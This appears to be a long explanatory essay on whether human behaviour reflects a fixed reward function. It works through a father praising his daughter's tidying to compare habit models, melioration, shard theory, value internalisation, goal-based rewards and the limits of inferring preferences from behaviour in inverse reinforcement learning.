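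*Habits without values* also explains why animals form habits more readily when food becomes available only after some time has passed than when it comes after a certain number of lever presses. In the first case, extra presses earn nothing, and in the model, planning has less influence when acting more often makes little difference to the reward. A father who praises the first tidying of each week might therefore produce a stronger habit than one who praises every third tidying, even if both give the same amount of praise.

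This result came from simulations, as The Brown Daily Herald noted in *Study suggests habits formed by repetition, not reward* (2019). Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on people in *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*. One of their tasks varied how often participants chose an option independently of its value, and another offered no external reward. The more often people had made a choice in training, the stronger their habit was afterwards. But this measure had little relation to older laboratory measures of habit, and none of the measures matched people's reports of their everyday habits. It is therefore unclear how far the result applies to everyday behaviour such as tidying.

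Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, reanalysed seven datasets covering 594 people, some as young as eight. In most of them, participants learnt by trial and error which of three keys went with each picture, and a computer told them after each press whether they were right. People avoided wrong keys they had already tried when they had only a few pictures to learn, but in four of the five datasets that included sets of six, they seemed to ignore their past errors when learning that many. Late in learning, participants in two datasets favoured the mistake they had made more often, which they would not do if they lowered their estimate of a key's value after each error.

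The model that fitted best combined a quick but limited memory for what had worked with a slow habit process, which made a person more likely to press a key again each time they pressed it, right or wrong. In simulations of a simpler task, the habit process alone performed at chance. When memory guided some of the choices, the habit process strengthened those choices and came to look like learning from reward. Praise could work in the same way on a child who remembers yesterday's praise and tidies to get more of it, because the tidying itself would build the habit. Collins accepts that some untested form of reward learning might also explain the errors. Collins also notes that people tested long after training, when short-term memory cannot help them, choose roughly as standard reward learning predicts.

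There is also a possible mechanism in the brain. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, trained mice to go left or right depending on the pitch of a sound. In one region, the tail of the striatum, dopamine rose when a mouse moved. The rise shrank as the mouse learnt which movement went with which sound, and grew again when an unfamiliar noise replaced the usual one. Rewards that were larger or smaller than expected did not significantly change the dopamine response. The term (a − old H) in the formula behaves in the same way. Stimulating dopamine there made the mice more likely to repeat the movement they had made to that sound. The experiment does not show whether people have the same signal.

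### The matching law

A defender of fixed rewards might reply that none of this matters much. Someone who repeats whatever has paid off will usually end up doing what pays best, so she will behave as if she were maximising. The psychologist Richard Herrnstein studied how animals divide their choices between two sources of food, and about 60 years ago he proposed the matching law:

B₁ / (B₁ + B₂) = R₁ / (R₁ + R₂)

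B₁ and B₂ count how often the animal chooses each option, and R₁ and R₂ count the rewards it gets from each. For example, a pigeon that gets 30 of its 40 pellets from the left button should make 75% of its pecks there. Researchers have reported matching in pigeons, mice, rats, monkeys and people, according to *Entropy-based metrics for predicting choice behavior based on local response to reward*, though most studies find that animals choose the better option somewhat less than the law predicts.

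Matching does not by itself show that an animal isn't maximising. The matching law holds most consistently when food becomes available at each button after a delay and stays there until the animal collects it. An occasional peck at the poorer button is then worthwhile because food may be waiting there, and *Matching Behavior as a Tradeoff Between Reward Maximization and Demands* describes matching as optimal or nearly so in this case. If each peck has a fixed chance of producing food, say 70% on the left and 30% on the right, the best policy is to peck only on the left. *When Does Reward Maximization Lead to Matching Law?* points out that this policy also obeys the matching law, since all the pecks and all the rewards are on the left.

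### Melioration, or always taking the better current payoff

Herrnstein and his colleague William Vaughan proposed that matching comes from a simpler process, which they called melioration. The animal shifts towards whichever option has recently paid more for the time spent on it. *Melioration Learning in Two-Person Games* gives the rule as

dx/dt = f(v₁ − v₂)

where x is the share of choices that go to option 1, and v₁ and v₂ are the recent rates of reward from the two options. The function f is zero when the rates are equal and rises with the gap between them. The animal therefore stops shifting when both options pay at the same rate, or when it has given up one of them entirely. *The active time model of concurrent choice* shows how this leads to matching. If T₁ and T₂ are the times spent on the options, then matching in time means T₁/T₂ = R₁/R₂, and rearranging gives R₁/T₁ = R₂/T₂, which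 is the condition of equal rates.

The trouble comes when a choice changes later rewards. Suppose a person chooses repeatedly between A and B, and x is the share of her last ten choices that were A. Choosing A gives a reward of 5 − 4x, and choosing B gives 3 − 4x.

| Share of recent choices that went to A | A pays | B pays | Average payoff if she keeps to this share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
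| 0.25 | 4 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 2 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

A always pays 2 more than B, so someone who follows the better current payoff moves towards A until she chooses nothing else. She then earns 1 a turn, when she could have earned 3 by always choosing B. The average payoff is

x(5 − 4x) + (1 − x)(3 − 4x) = 3 − 2x

which falls as x rises. Compared with choosing B, choosing A once gains her 2 immediately. But it also makes x higher by a tenth for the next ten turns, which takes 0.4 off each of them, or 4 in all.

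She is also unlikely to discover this by experimenting. If she has been choosing only A and tries B, she gets −1 instead of 1. She would have to choose B seven times in a row before a single turn gave her more than 1.

Herrnstein and Prelec (1991), in *Melioration*, argued that many everyday choices are like this, including how often people exercise, how much they save and how much they spend on lottery tickets. No single choice matters much, but together they can leave a person predictably worse off by her own preferences. On any given evening, staying on the sofa may be better than going for a run, even for someone who would be happier as a regular runner.

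A fixed reward could still explain a person who always chooses A, if she is impatient enough. With a discount factor below about 0.87 per turn, the immediate gain of 2 outweighs the discounted loss of 0.4 on each of the next ten turns. *Melioration as rational choice* (Sims, Neth and colleagues, 2013) describes melioration as ignoring the effect of present actions on future utility, which from the outside looks the same as caring very little about the future. Explaining the payoffs to her could distinguish the two. She should switch to B if she had merely overlooked the effect of her choices, but stay with A if she is impatient. *Utility Maximization and Melioration* (Herrnstein, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1993) reports experiments in which volunteers earned money by making choices of this general kind.

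Staddon (1992), in *Rationality, melioration and law-of-effect models for choice*, complained that melioration is poorly defined and refers only to the recent past, although he also faulted rational choice for being too flexible. Melioration does not specify how far back "recent" goes, so the simulations in *The active time model of concurrent choice* had to try windows of 15, 30 and 60 time units.

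### Reinforcement as the source of what people want

Praise might also make the child want new things other than praise. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, made a similar argument about machines and people in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). In Turner's example, someone goes for pizza with friends after work. The taste of the first bite releases reward in the brain, and the brain then strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to it, such as "the pizza shop is nearby" or "it'll be fun to hang out with my friends". Few of these thoughts are about reward, so the person becomes more inclined to see friends and eat pizza, but not necessarily to seek reward.

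Turner calls someone a reward optimiser if they would reliably choose reward without pizza over pizza without reward. There are proofs that some learning algorithms find the policy that earns the most reward, but they assume conditions such as trying every action. Turner argues that if these proofs applied to people, anyone who would find cocaine extremely rewarding would end up travelling across the world to take it. But most people never try it, so their brains never strengthen the decision to take it, and what they already care about gives them reasons to avoid it.

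Turner and Quintin Pope developed this into shard theory. *Shard Theory*, an overview that another researcher wrote with their feedback, defines a shard as an influence on behaviour that past reinforcement has built up and that becomes active in particular settings. For example, when a baby happens to get a lollipop onto his tongue, inborn circuits respond to the sugar by strengthening whatever his brain was just doing. After enough lollipops, seeing a bright red disc makes him reach for it. If crying has also brought lollipops closer, the crying and the reaching can join into a larger shard. The inborn circuits are crude, so they also strengthen many things that merely happened to come before the sugar.

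As people grow up, their shards can start to anticipate and work against one another. The overview gives the example of someone who turns down a place at a leading law school because she fears becoming more egotistical there. This is puzzling if she has a fixed utility function and going there would help her get what she wants. In shard theory, her other concerns block a choice that would strengthen her egotism. A drinker who avoids bars but binges once inside one would be acting on different shards in different settings.

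Like the hypothesis of an inborn reward for approval, shard theory is compatible with the brain's reward function staying fixed while a person's wants change. It is also compatible with something like maximising, since a person whose shards bargained perfectly with one another would behave much like someone with a single utility function.

### People also plan

People often act for the sake of an expected reward, which counts against this view. A child whose father promises praise for tidying for the first time can tidy that same evening, before praise has strengthened any habit. Turner admits that some people care strongly about reward, and suspects that most people, unless they were really hungry, would choose the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. People with that preference come close to being reward optimisers by Turner's own definition, though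 Turner doubts that pleasure and the brain's learning signal are the same thing.

Some choices in laboratory experiments are also hard to explain with the simple law of effect. *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* (2026) examines people who repeatedly pressed one of four keys to earn between 1 and 100 points. In the model an AI system found for their behaviour, the latest reward from a key replaces the person's earlier estimate of that key, and rewards also raise the estimates of the keys the person did not press. The latest reward therefore encourages people to repeat their choice, while older rewards encourage them to switch. If reward simply strengthened the action before it, older rewards should encourage repetition too.

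In *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior*, Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) argue that some habits do not depend on goals, but they reject the idea that behaviour must be either wholly goal-directed or wholly habitual. They think researchers should study when each guides behaviour and how they interact. This seems right for the child, who could tidy out of habit most evenings and still think about it when her father promises something special.

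Some human desires are also hard to trace to reinforcement. A woman who leaves money to a charity in her will cares about events after her death, which cannot reinforce anything she does. A shard theorist could answer that reinforcement earlier in her life made her generous, but that answer is easy to give and explains little unless someone can say which experiences would have made her different. The overview of shard theory adds that older people can recognise a mistake long after making it and learn from it, even though nothing punishes them at the time, and the inborn circuits should be too crude to make that connection. The overview's author thought the theory would probably not work out.

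### What happens when the praise stops or the child no longer wants it

Suppose the father tells his daughter that he will no longer praise her for tidying, and she believes him. Or suppose he still praises her, but they have quarrelled and she no longer values his praise. The accounts differ about what she will do next.

| Account | He stops praising her | She no longer wants his praise |
|---|---|---|
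| Planning for a fixed reward | 27% at once | 27% at once |
| Law of effect | High at first, then falls as she tidies without praise | High at first, then falls once she has heard praise she does not want |
| Repetition alone | No systematic change | No systematic change |
| Half habit, half planning, after 60 praised evenings | 56%, then slowly back towards 27% | 56%, then slowly back towards 27% |

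She has to know about the change, because her behaviour would also decline slowly under a fixed reward if she were still finding out. Researchers make the comparison in the last column with outcome devaluation, in which they make a result less wanted and check whether people still act to get it.

If habit plays a part, she should also tidy more after a longer period of praise. In the model that averages habit and planning, she would tidy on 43% of evenings just after two weeks of praise ended, and on 56% just after 60 evenings of praise ended. If she were only planning, the figure would be 27% in both cases. The setting should matter too, because a habit triggered by the sight of her own toy box may not appear at her grandmother's house. In shard theory, what she learns also depends on what she was thinking about when her father praised her. If she was thinking about him, she might tidy only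 when he is around, but if she was absorbed in fitting the blocks into the box, she might keep doing it alone.

Neither the law of effect nor the mixture of habit and planning would explain her settling below 27%, because habits left over from the praise can only keep her tidying for longer. If many children ended up at 15% after a period of praise, a researcher would have to look for another effect of the praise, such as a change in how much they like tidying.

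## The view that what people find rewarding itself changes

A month of praise might change how much the child likes tidying. She could start to care about having a tidy room, or start to see tidying as a chore. An observer who fitted one reward function to the whole year would then be mixing several together. Researchers have described different ways this could happen. The child may adopt her father's approval as a value of her own, take up a goal that makes new things rewarding, or have no stored preference about tidying and work one out each evening.

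### A family of reward functions

Carroll and colleagues defined a changing reward formally, in what they call a Dynamic Reward Markov decision process:

M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

S and A are the sets of states and actions, as in an ordinary Markov decision process. Θ is the set of cognitive states θ a person can be in. A cognitive state includes anything about the person that affects how she evaluates events, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ(s, a, s′), where s′ is the next state. T gives the joint probability of the next state and the next cognitive state, so an action can change what the person finds rewarding as well as the world around her.

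Carroll and colleagues call a case "normatively ambiguous" if no policy is optimal under every reward function the person could come to have. They had in mind an AI system that acts for a person, but the definition also fits the child. Suppose that tidying with nobody watching is worth −1 to her before the month of praise and 0.5 after it. She would then tidy alone on 27% of evenings before the praise and 62% after it. Leaving the toys is better under her first reward function and tidying is better under her later one, so no policy is optimal under both.

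In one of their examples, a player in a cooking game can deliver onions or plates of soup, and doing either task makes her enjoy it more. Her reward is the change in the game's score, plus θ for each onion and 1 − θ for each plate. Delivering an onion changes θ to ½(1 + θ), and delivering a plate changes it to ½θ. If θ starts at 0, meaning she gets no enjoyment from delivering onions, it rises to 0.5 after one onion, 0.75 after two and 0.875 after three. This is the habit formula of Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig with α at ½, except that θ measures enjoyment instead of habit strength. An observer who only counted onions would have trouble telling whether the player was forming a habit or coming to enjoy the task more.

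Carroll and colleagues also discuss whether hunger, satiation and changed beliefs should count as changes of reward, and are inclined to think that they generally should not. It seems strange to them to say that someone's reward function has changed if she wants something different from an AI system only because she has learnt a new fact. But leaving such factors out requires a way to separate them from preferences, which existing methods mostly lack. So they informally define a person's reward function at a given moment as whatever the best available learning technique would produce if applied to her then.

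By this definition, hunger counts as changing a person's reward until someone builds a technique that accounts for hunger. That is practical for engineers, who have to work with the output of their methods. It also greatly weakens the claim that rewards change, because the apparent change may come from how reward is measured. Carroll and colleagues accept this, and doubt that anyone could identify a person's "true" reward function even if she had one.

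The view needs a rule for how θ changes, because if θ could change in any way, the view would fit all behaviour and predict nothing. In *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023) estimate this rule from data. They assume that a person acts roughly optimally for her current θ, and search for the rule that makes her recorded actions most probable. In their method, θ can stand for a preference, a goal or a belief about how a robot moves. In their study with real people, a robot arm taught participants to steer it better, so the study tested the method on people's understanding of a robot. Tracking a change in what people value may be harder.

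### Approval that the child makes her own

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024), in *Value Internalization*, ask how a child can keep doing what a carer rewarded once the carer is no longer there. They propose that she learns to predict the carer's rewards and then uses her predictions as rewards. In their model, her total reward is

U = R_e + P·R_s + (1 − P)·R_i

where R_e is the reward from the environment, including the cost of effort, R_s is the social reward from the carer, and R_i is the internal reward. P is 1 when the carer is present and 0 when the carer is absent.

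While the carer is present, the learner stores each social reward it receives. A neural network trains on these records to predict the reward for a given action in a given situation. When the carer leaves, the network's prediction replaces the missing reward, and the learner keeps adjusting its behaviour to get as much reward as it can.

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner tested this in simulations. A learner moved around a five-by-five grid with three obstacles. Each step forward reduced its reward by 0.045, and a carer gave it 0.4 whenever it reached a green square. The carer left after 6,000 rounds. A learner with no internal reward soon stopped reaching the square, because moving now only reduced its reward. When the learner had an internal reward, it reached the square as often as one whose carer had stayed.

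The internal reward also helped in unfamiliar surroundings. Some learners trained with one obstacle and then faced five after the carer left. Those with an internal reward did better than those that stopped learning at that point, and not significantly worse than learners that still received the carer's real rewards. In another simulation, the carer rewarded the learner when a second player reached its goal, which required the learner to move a boulder out of the way. The learner kept helping after the carer left.

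Internalisation can go wrong if the learner has too little experience. When Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained the network on a twelfth of the data, the learner earned more and more internal reward by moving in loops and reached the square less often. Similarly, a child who has heard little praise might conclude that her father likes the sound of the toy box closing, and keep closing the box while it is empty.

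These simulations show that an internal reward is enough to keep behaviour going, but they contain no data from children. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner take it as clear that people do not lose socially rewarded behaviour when the rewards disappear, and they did not test habit as an alternative explanation. Their formula also has an odd consequence for a father who is at home but has stopped praising his daughter:

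| Situation after a month of praise | Value of tidying | Evenings on which she tidies |
|---|---|---|
| Father present and praising | −1 + 3 = 2 | 88% |
| Father away | −1 + 3 (predicted praise) = 2 | 88% |
| Father present but silent | −1 + 0 = −1 | 27% |

The internal reward counts only when the father is away, so the daughter should tidy more when he is out than when he watches in silence. If her network kept training, it would also learn from his silence to predict less praise. The model therefore fits a parent's absence better than a parent's loss of interest.

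Rigoli (2026), in *On the origin of the reward function*, asks how something people want only as a means can become an end in itself. The clearest evidence Rigoli reviews is an experiment on rats. The rats saw a visual cue before receiving sugar water. The experimenters then made the sugar water unattractive by pairing it with a drug that causes sickness. Finally, they gave the rats a lever that produced the cue but no sugar water, and the rats pressed it. The rats no longer wanted the sugar water, so they were apparently working for the cue itself. An old habit would not explain this, because the rats had to learn to press the lever for the cue.

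A tidy room could acquire value for the child in the same way, by regularly coming before praise. Rigoli cites the standard Rescorla–Wagner rule for this kind of learning, which has the same form as the Q-learning rule. Each time, the acquired value V moves a fraction α of the way towards the reward that follows. If praise is worth 3 and α is 0.1, a tidy room is worth about 1.95 to her after ten praised evenings. If the praise then stops, tidying is worth −1 + 1.95 = 0.95, and she tidies on 72% of evenings at first. Each time she tidies without praise, V falls by a tenth. After ten such evenings, she tidies 42% of the time, and the rate slowly falls back towards 27%.

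In animal experiments, acquired rewards fade when the original reward no longer follows, but Rigoli notes that human ethical values mostly form early in life and then change little, which suggests that some acquired rewards last much longer. Rigoli also suggests how a person might come to value something as abstract as respecting tradition. Social approval would first make her value particular acts, such as wearing traditional clothes, and she would then infer what those acts have in common. Rigoli acknowledges that this idea is speculative.

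### Goals that make things rewarding

What a person finds rewarding may also change within seconds, when she takes up a new goal. Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *A goal-centric outlook on learning*, compare two skiers on the same slope, one looking for friends and one trying to win a slalom race. Seeing the friends is rewarding only for the skier who is looking for them. They also mention marathon runners, whose satisfaction with a finishing time depends on the time they aimed for.

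A goal can be elaborate. In *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024) represent a goal as a short computer program that takes a record of someone's actions and returns a score. They asked people to invent single-player games in a simulated child's bedroom, and translated 98 of these games into programs by hand. One game involved throwing a block onto the desk without leaving the rug or breaking anything on the desk. A child could make a similar game of tidying, with a point for each toy she throws into the box from the rug. She would score nothing for walking over and dropping a toy in, although it would end up in the same place.

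The games shared many parts. Five structures accounted for almost half of everything in the programs, while half of the 126 structures appeared only once. People may therefore be able to produce new reward functions easily by recombining familiar pieces. However, the study recorded the goals people could describe and did not measure how rewarding it was to score points in the games.

Other experiments tested whether people can learn from an outcome that matters only because it is the current goal. In Molinaro and Collins (2025), *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning*, participants matched keys to pictures, as in the datasets that Collins reanalysed. In some rounds, a correct answer earned a point. In others, participants first saw two abstract images, one labelled "goal" and the other "nongoal", and a correct answer brought up the goal image.

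People learnt from the images, but less well than from points. Their learning also got worse as the number of goal images in a round rose from one to four. In a second experiment, 51 people learnt better when they could identify all the goal images by a simple rule, such as whether an image was filled in. Molinaro and Collins think people first keep a goal in working memory, which leaves less room for learning, and later replace it with a simpler rule they can apply automatically. An earlier brain-imaging study, *Executive Function Assigns Value to Novel Goal-Congruent Outcomes*, found that new images could stand in for rewards and produce reward-like signals in the brain.

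A defender of fixed rewards can reply that the participants never valued the images. Rigoli points out that someone who follows an experimenter's instructions may do so to feel capable, to avoid boredom or to win the experimenter's admiration. These motives could stay the same while the goals change. In their 2023 review, Molinaro and Collins themselves propose that people choose goals by estimating how valuable each one is, using experience, prediction or what others pursue. If so, a fixed reward function could still determine which goals are worth adopting. They admit that the theory can become circular, because goals and value each determine the other.

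However, people often keep to a goal after a better one becomes available. The review describes experiments in which participants had to reach either of two equally distant targets as fast as possible. An apparently random disruption then moved them closer to the target they had not chosen, but they typically carried on towards the original one. Adopting a goal seems to have given it extra value. In *The adaptive value of stubborn goals*, Holton, Niv and O'Reilly argue that this persistence saves mental effort, protects people from distraction and keeps them motivated when no tangible reward is near. A fixed reward function that penalised mental effort might therefore also explain the persistence.

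### Preferences built at the moment of choice

The child may not have a stored value for tidying. According to research associated with the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, people often construct a preference when they have to choose. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to criticise treating preferences as the basic facts about what a person wants.

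One proposal models a choice in three stages. The person evaluates the options by several standards, combines the results into an overall ranking if she can, and then decides what to do. Suppose a child can either tidy her toys or leave them out. Tidying scores 2 for being helpful and −1.5 for being fun, and leaving the toys scores 0 for both. On a quiet evening she gives the standards equal weight, so tidying is worth 0.25 and she does it 56% of the time. When a friend is visiting, fun gets three-quarters of the weight, so tidying is worth −0.625 and she does it 35% of the time. Her preference changes because she weights the standards differently, even though the standards themselves stay the same.

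Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object on philosophical grounds that a preference contains very little information. We can learn from it that someone ranks one option above another, but not why. A child who prefers tidying because it is helpful and a child who prefers it because she likes throwing toys might behave identically at home but quite differently at a friend's house. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think we need to know the children's reasons to predict what they would do there and what they would endorse on reflection. These reasons involve concepts such as beauty, humour and health, which both describe a thing and evaluate it.

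Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see merit in trying to save the reward function by making helpfulness and fun inputs to it, but argue that this assumes people can always trade their values off against one another. They give the example of someone who must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and emigrating to a country with material security but no political freedom. She may neither prefer one option nor find them equally good. If she found them equally good, a small improvement to one, such as a slightly better flat abroad, should decide her choice. If she is still torn after that improvement, her position can't be described by assigning a single number to each option.

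The argument is weaker for everyday choices. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that people buying groceries or planning a trip usually know how to weigh cost against quality, and that a reward function can represent their preferences there. Tidying toys is probably closer to buying groceries than to emigrating. The child's changing weights also don't show that her underlying values have changed, and an observer who knew when friends were visiting could include the visits in the state.

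Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that values themselves can change, and that people sometimes change them on purpose. For example, someone may practise an art to appreciate it better. Stigler and Becker would say that she was building up skill and that her tastes stayed the same. The two descriptions differ most when the person becomes no better informed or more skilled, as when she gradually loses an old interest. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that people have preferences on several levels and over different periods. A child may want to keep playing tonight and also want to be a helpful daughter, and it is unclear which an observer should treat as her real preference.

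### Where the child's tidying could settle

If rewards can change, the child may settle above or below 27% of evenings once she has learnt that the praise has stopped. She could settle above it if she had come to care about a tidy room. If she kept caring and a tidy room was worth 1.5 to her, tidying would be worth 0.5 in total and she would do it on 62% of evenings, even if she had got no quicker at it.

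She could settle below 27% if the praise had displaced a goal. Suppose the work of tidying has always been worth −1.7 to her, but she used to make a game of it that was worth 0.7, for a total of −1. Once her father starts praising her, she treats tidying as a job and stops playing the game. When the praise stops, only the −1.7 is left, and she tidies on 15% of evenings. This would be an overjustification effect, which neither a leftover habit nor a simple fixed reward can explain. To test this explanation, a researcher would have to check whether she played a game before the praise began and then stopped.

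If the tidy room has become an end in itself, she would keep tidying after a quarrel with her father, as the rats did with the cue. A habit would also survive the quarrel for a while, so the researcher could lock the toy box as well. If she wants a clear floor, she would then look for a shelf or a basket, which she would have no reason to do if she were only in the habit of putting toys in the box.

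If she constructs her preference each evening, she may never settle into a single rate of tidying. She would then probably tidy more often when her father asks whether she would like to help him than when he asks whether she has finished playing, because the first question makes her think about being helpful and the second makes her think about the game.

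## The view that behaviour alone cannot settle the question

One observer can describe the child as maximising a fixed reward, whatever rate of tidying she settles at, while another can attribute the same behaviour to habit or to a change in what she likes. Some researchers conclude that no record of behaviour, however long, can show what a person finds rewarding unless the observer first assumes something about how people turn rewards into actions. Their results range from proofs that any reward would fit the behaviour to proofs that only a few details of the reward remain undetermined.

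### Rewards that fit any behaviour

If every action earns a reward of zero, whatever a child does is optimal. An observer who finds this answer too trivial can construct another reward function from her behaviour, giving 1 to whatever she does in each situation and 0 to everything else. If she tidies her toys on school nights and leaves them out at weekends, tidying earns 1 on a Tuesday and 0 on a Saturday, and she gets the maximum reward all week. But the observer has to know what she will do before he can write this function down, so he can't use it to predict her behaviour.

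It doesn't help to assume that she makes random errors of the Boltzmann kind. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from an earlier result about people who choose by a version of this rule. Take any policy π that gives every action some chance, and pick any number v(s) for each state. Then exactly one reward function produces that policy with those numbers as the long-run values of the states:

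r(s, a) = (1/β) × ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

where T is the probability of each next state s′. The simplest choice is to set every v to zero and β to 1. A child who tidies on 27% of evenings then gets ln 0.27 = −1.31 for tidying and ln 0.73 = −0.31 for leaving the toys. The gap is −1, as it was when she disliked the effort and heard no praise. If she tidied on 15% of evenings or 62%, the same formula would supply a reward for that too.

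### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer can infer about a person's preferences without knowing how rational she is. They modelled the person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour and includes her biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) fits if p(R) = π, where π is her actual policy. They assumed the observer already knows what she would do in every possible situation, so watching her for longer could not help.

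Every reward function fits any behaviour, because there is always a planner that leads from that reward to that behaviour. One such planner simply produces the behaviour regardless of the reward.

Suppose the child always tidies when her father is at home to praise her and never does when he is out. All of these pairs fit:

| Reward function | Planner |
|---|---|
| Praise is worth 3 and effort −1 | Takes the best action |
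| 0 for everything | Tidies when he is home and not when he is out, whatever the reward |
| 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |
| Praise is worth −3 and effort 1 | Takes the worst action |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the three pairs in the middle degenerate. The last row reverses both the planner and the reward in the first. In general, let −p be the planner that does with any reward what p would do with the negative of that reward. If p and R fit the behaviour, then −p and −R also fit it, because the two minus signs cancel.

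The reversal also works for a child who makes random errors. Let β be −1, so that she takes worse actions more often. With praise, tidying is worth 1 − 3 = −2 to her, and she does it on 88% of evenings. Without praise, it is worth 1, and she does it on 27%. The child who loves praise tidies at the same rates, even though this child hates praise and usually chooses the worse action.

Someone who only wants to predict her doesn't need to know which pair is right. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares this with physics, where two theories that will always make the same predictions are equally useful. But the difference matters to a father who wants to please his daughter, because the first row suggests that he should praise her and the last suggests that he should keep quiet. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to such cases. If a person's reward could be anything,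 then whatever a helper does, there is a reward function under which the helper's loss is at least half the largest possible loss.

### Why simplicity does not pick out the right pair

Preferring the simplest explanation does little to rule out the degenerate pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a thing. Suppose the simplest pair of planner and reward that fits the child takes a program of 10,000 bits. A short instruction applies the planner to the reward, which gives her behaviour. Another short instruction turns her behaviour into one of the degenerate pairs, for example by giving a reward of 1 to whatever she does. If the two instructions take 100 bits, each degenerate pair takes at most 10,100 bits, so the degenerate pairs are always close to the simplest. The pair with the opposite reward is only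 two minus signs longer than the sensible one.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible pair is much longer than the degenerate ones, mainly because a sensible account of a person must also specify which of her actions are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. We call this a bias, unlike paying more for better chocolate, but nothing in the purchases themselves distinguishes the two. The degenerate pairs don't have to make such distinctions because they imply either that the person never makes a mistake or that she makes the same one every time.

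The conjecture is the weakest step in the argument. The shortest program for a person's behaviour might already represent what she wants and how she pursues it. In that case the sensible pair would add very little complexity, and the detail about her biases would show only that people are complicated. Nobody knows the shortest program for a person, so the question is open. Even if this objection is right, the opposite reward remains about as simple as the sensible one.

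The argument also depends on the programming language. A language could be designed to write the sensible pair as the single symbol 0 and every other pair with millions of symbols. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring a "reasonable" one, in which steps like reversing a sign are short, but acknowledge that nobody has settled what counts as reasonable. This seems to me a minor weakness, since anyone designing the special language would already have to know the right pair. The size of the extra instructions matters more. If each additional bit halves an explanation's probability, ten bits make it about a thousand times less likely, so an explanation close to the simplest can still be improbable.

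Other measures of simplicity don't solve the problem either. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't weaken the case for the zero reward. Some people have suggested requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex, which would exclude all three degenerate pairs. But an observer could meet this requirement by using one of the pairs for half of all situations and another for the rest.

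### Evidence from inside the head

The theorem is about behaviour, and an observer may have other evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and holds a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. Bob is betting confidently. Alice calls, which ends the hand. She may want the money and trust the odds, or she may want Bob to win because she is attracted to him, and judge from his confidence that he has the better cards. Her call fits both explanations. If we could see how she decided, we could check whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner.

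This works only if we know what the parts of her thinking stand for. A variable in a computer program might be labelled "chance of winning", but brains have no labels, so someone has to work out what each pattern of activity represents. Armstrong describes a machine whose wants cannot be determined even from a complete blueprint. It presses one button until somebody presses a switch, then presses a second button until somebody presses the switch again, and so on. It may want to press the first button, and the switch overrides that preference. It may want to press the second, and the switch frees it from an obligation to press the first. Or the switch may change which button it enjoys pressing. A father's praise could likewise override what his daughter wants, free her to do it, or change it.

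People nevertheless judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Since the theorem applies to them too, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions they did not learn by observation. They call these assumptions normative because they concern what counts as roughly rational behaviour and which desires are likely. For example, when a child drops her ice cream and cries, everyone assumes that she did not want to drop it.

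The agreement has limits. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and another in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a gambling puzzle and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Biology might supply some of the assumptions, because evolution presumably favoured planners that did tolerably well in our ancestors' environment. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that anyone could derive the assumptions this way in practice, and they point out that doing so would treat what evolution selected for as our own goals.

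I think the best reading of the theorem is that observers need to state their assumptions. It allows for planners that no one would seriously attribute to a child, such as one that always takes the worst action. A very modest assumption rules that planner out, but the assumption can't come from the record of the child's behaviour.

### What stays open when the planner is known

Suppose the observer does know the planner, and it follows the Boltzmann rule. Most of the rewards in the earlier table no longer fit. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which ones still do. The most important family comes from potential shaping:

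R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The potential Φ can be any function that assigns a number to each state and is zero where the process ends. The child in effect gains a state's Φ when she enters it and loses the same amount when she leaves, so her choices stay the same.

Suppose that a girl's father praises her at bedtime, an hour after she puts her toys away, and that rewards aren't discounted over that hour. Let Φ be 3 for the state "bedtime, with the toys put away" and 0 for every other state.

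| Step | Original reward | Change from shaping | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying | −1 | 3 − 0 | 2 |
| Hearing praise at bedtime | 3 | 0 − 3 | 0 |
| Total | 2 | 0 | 2 |

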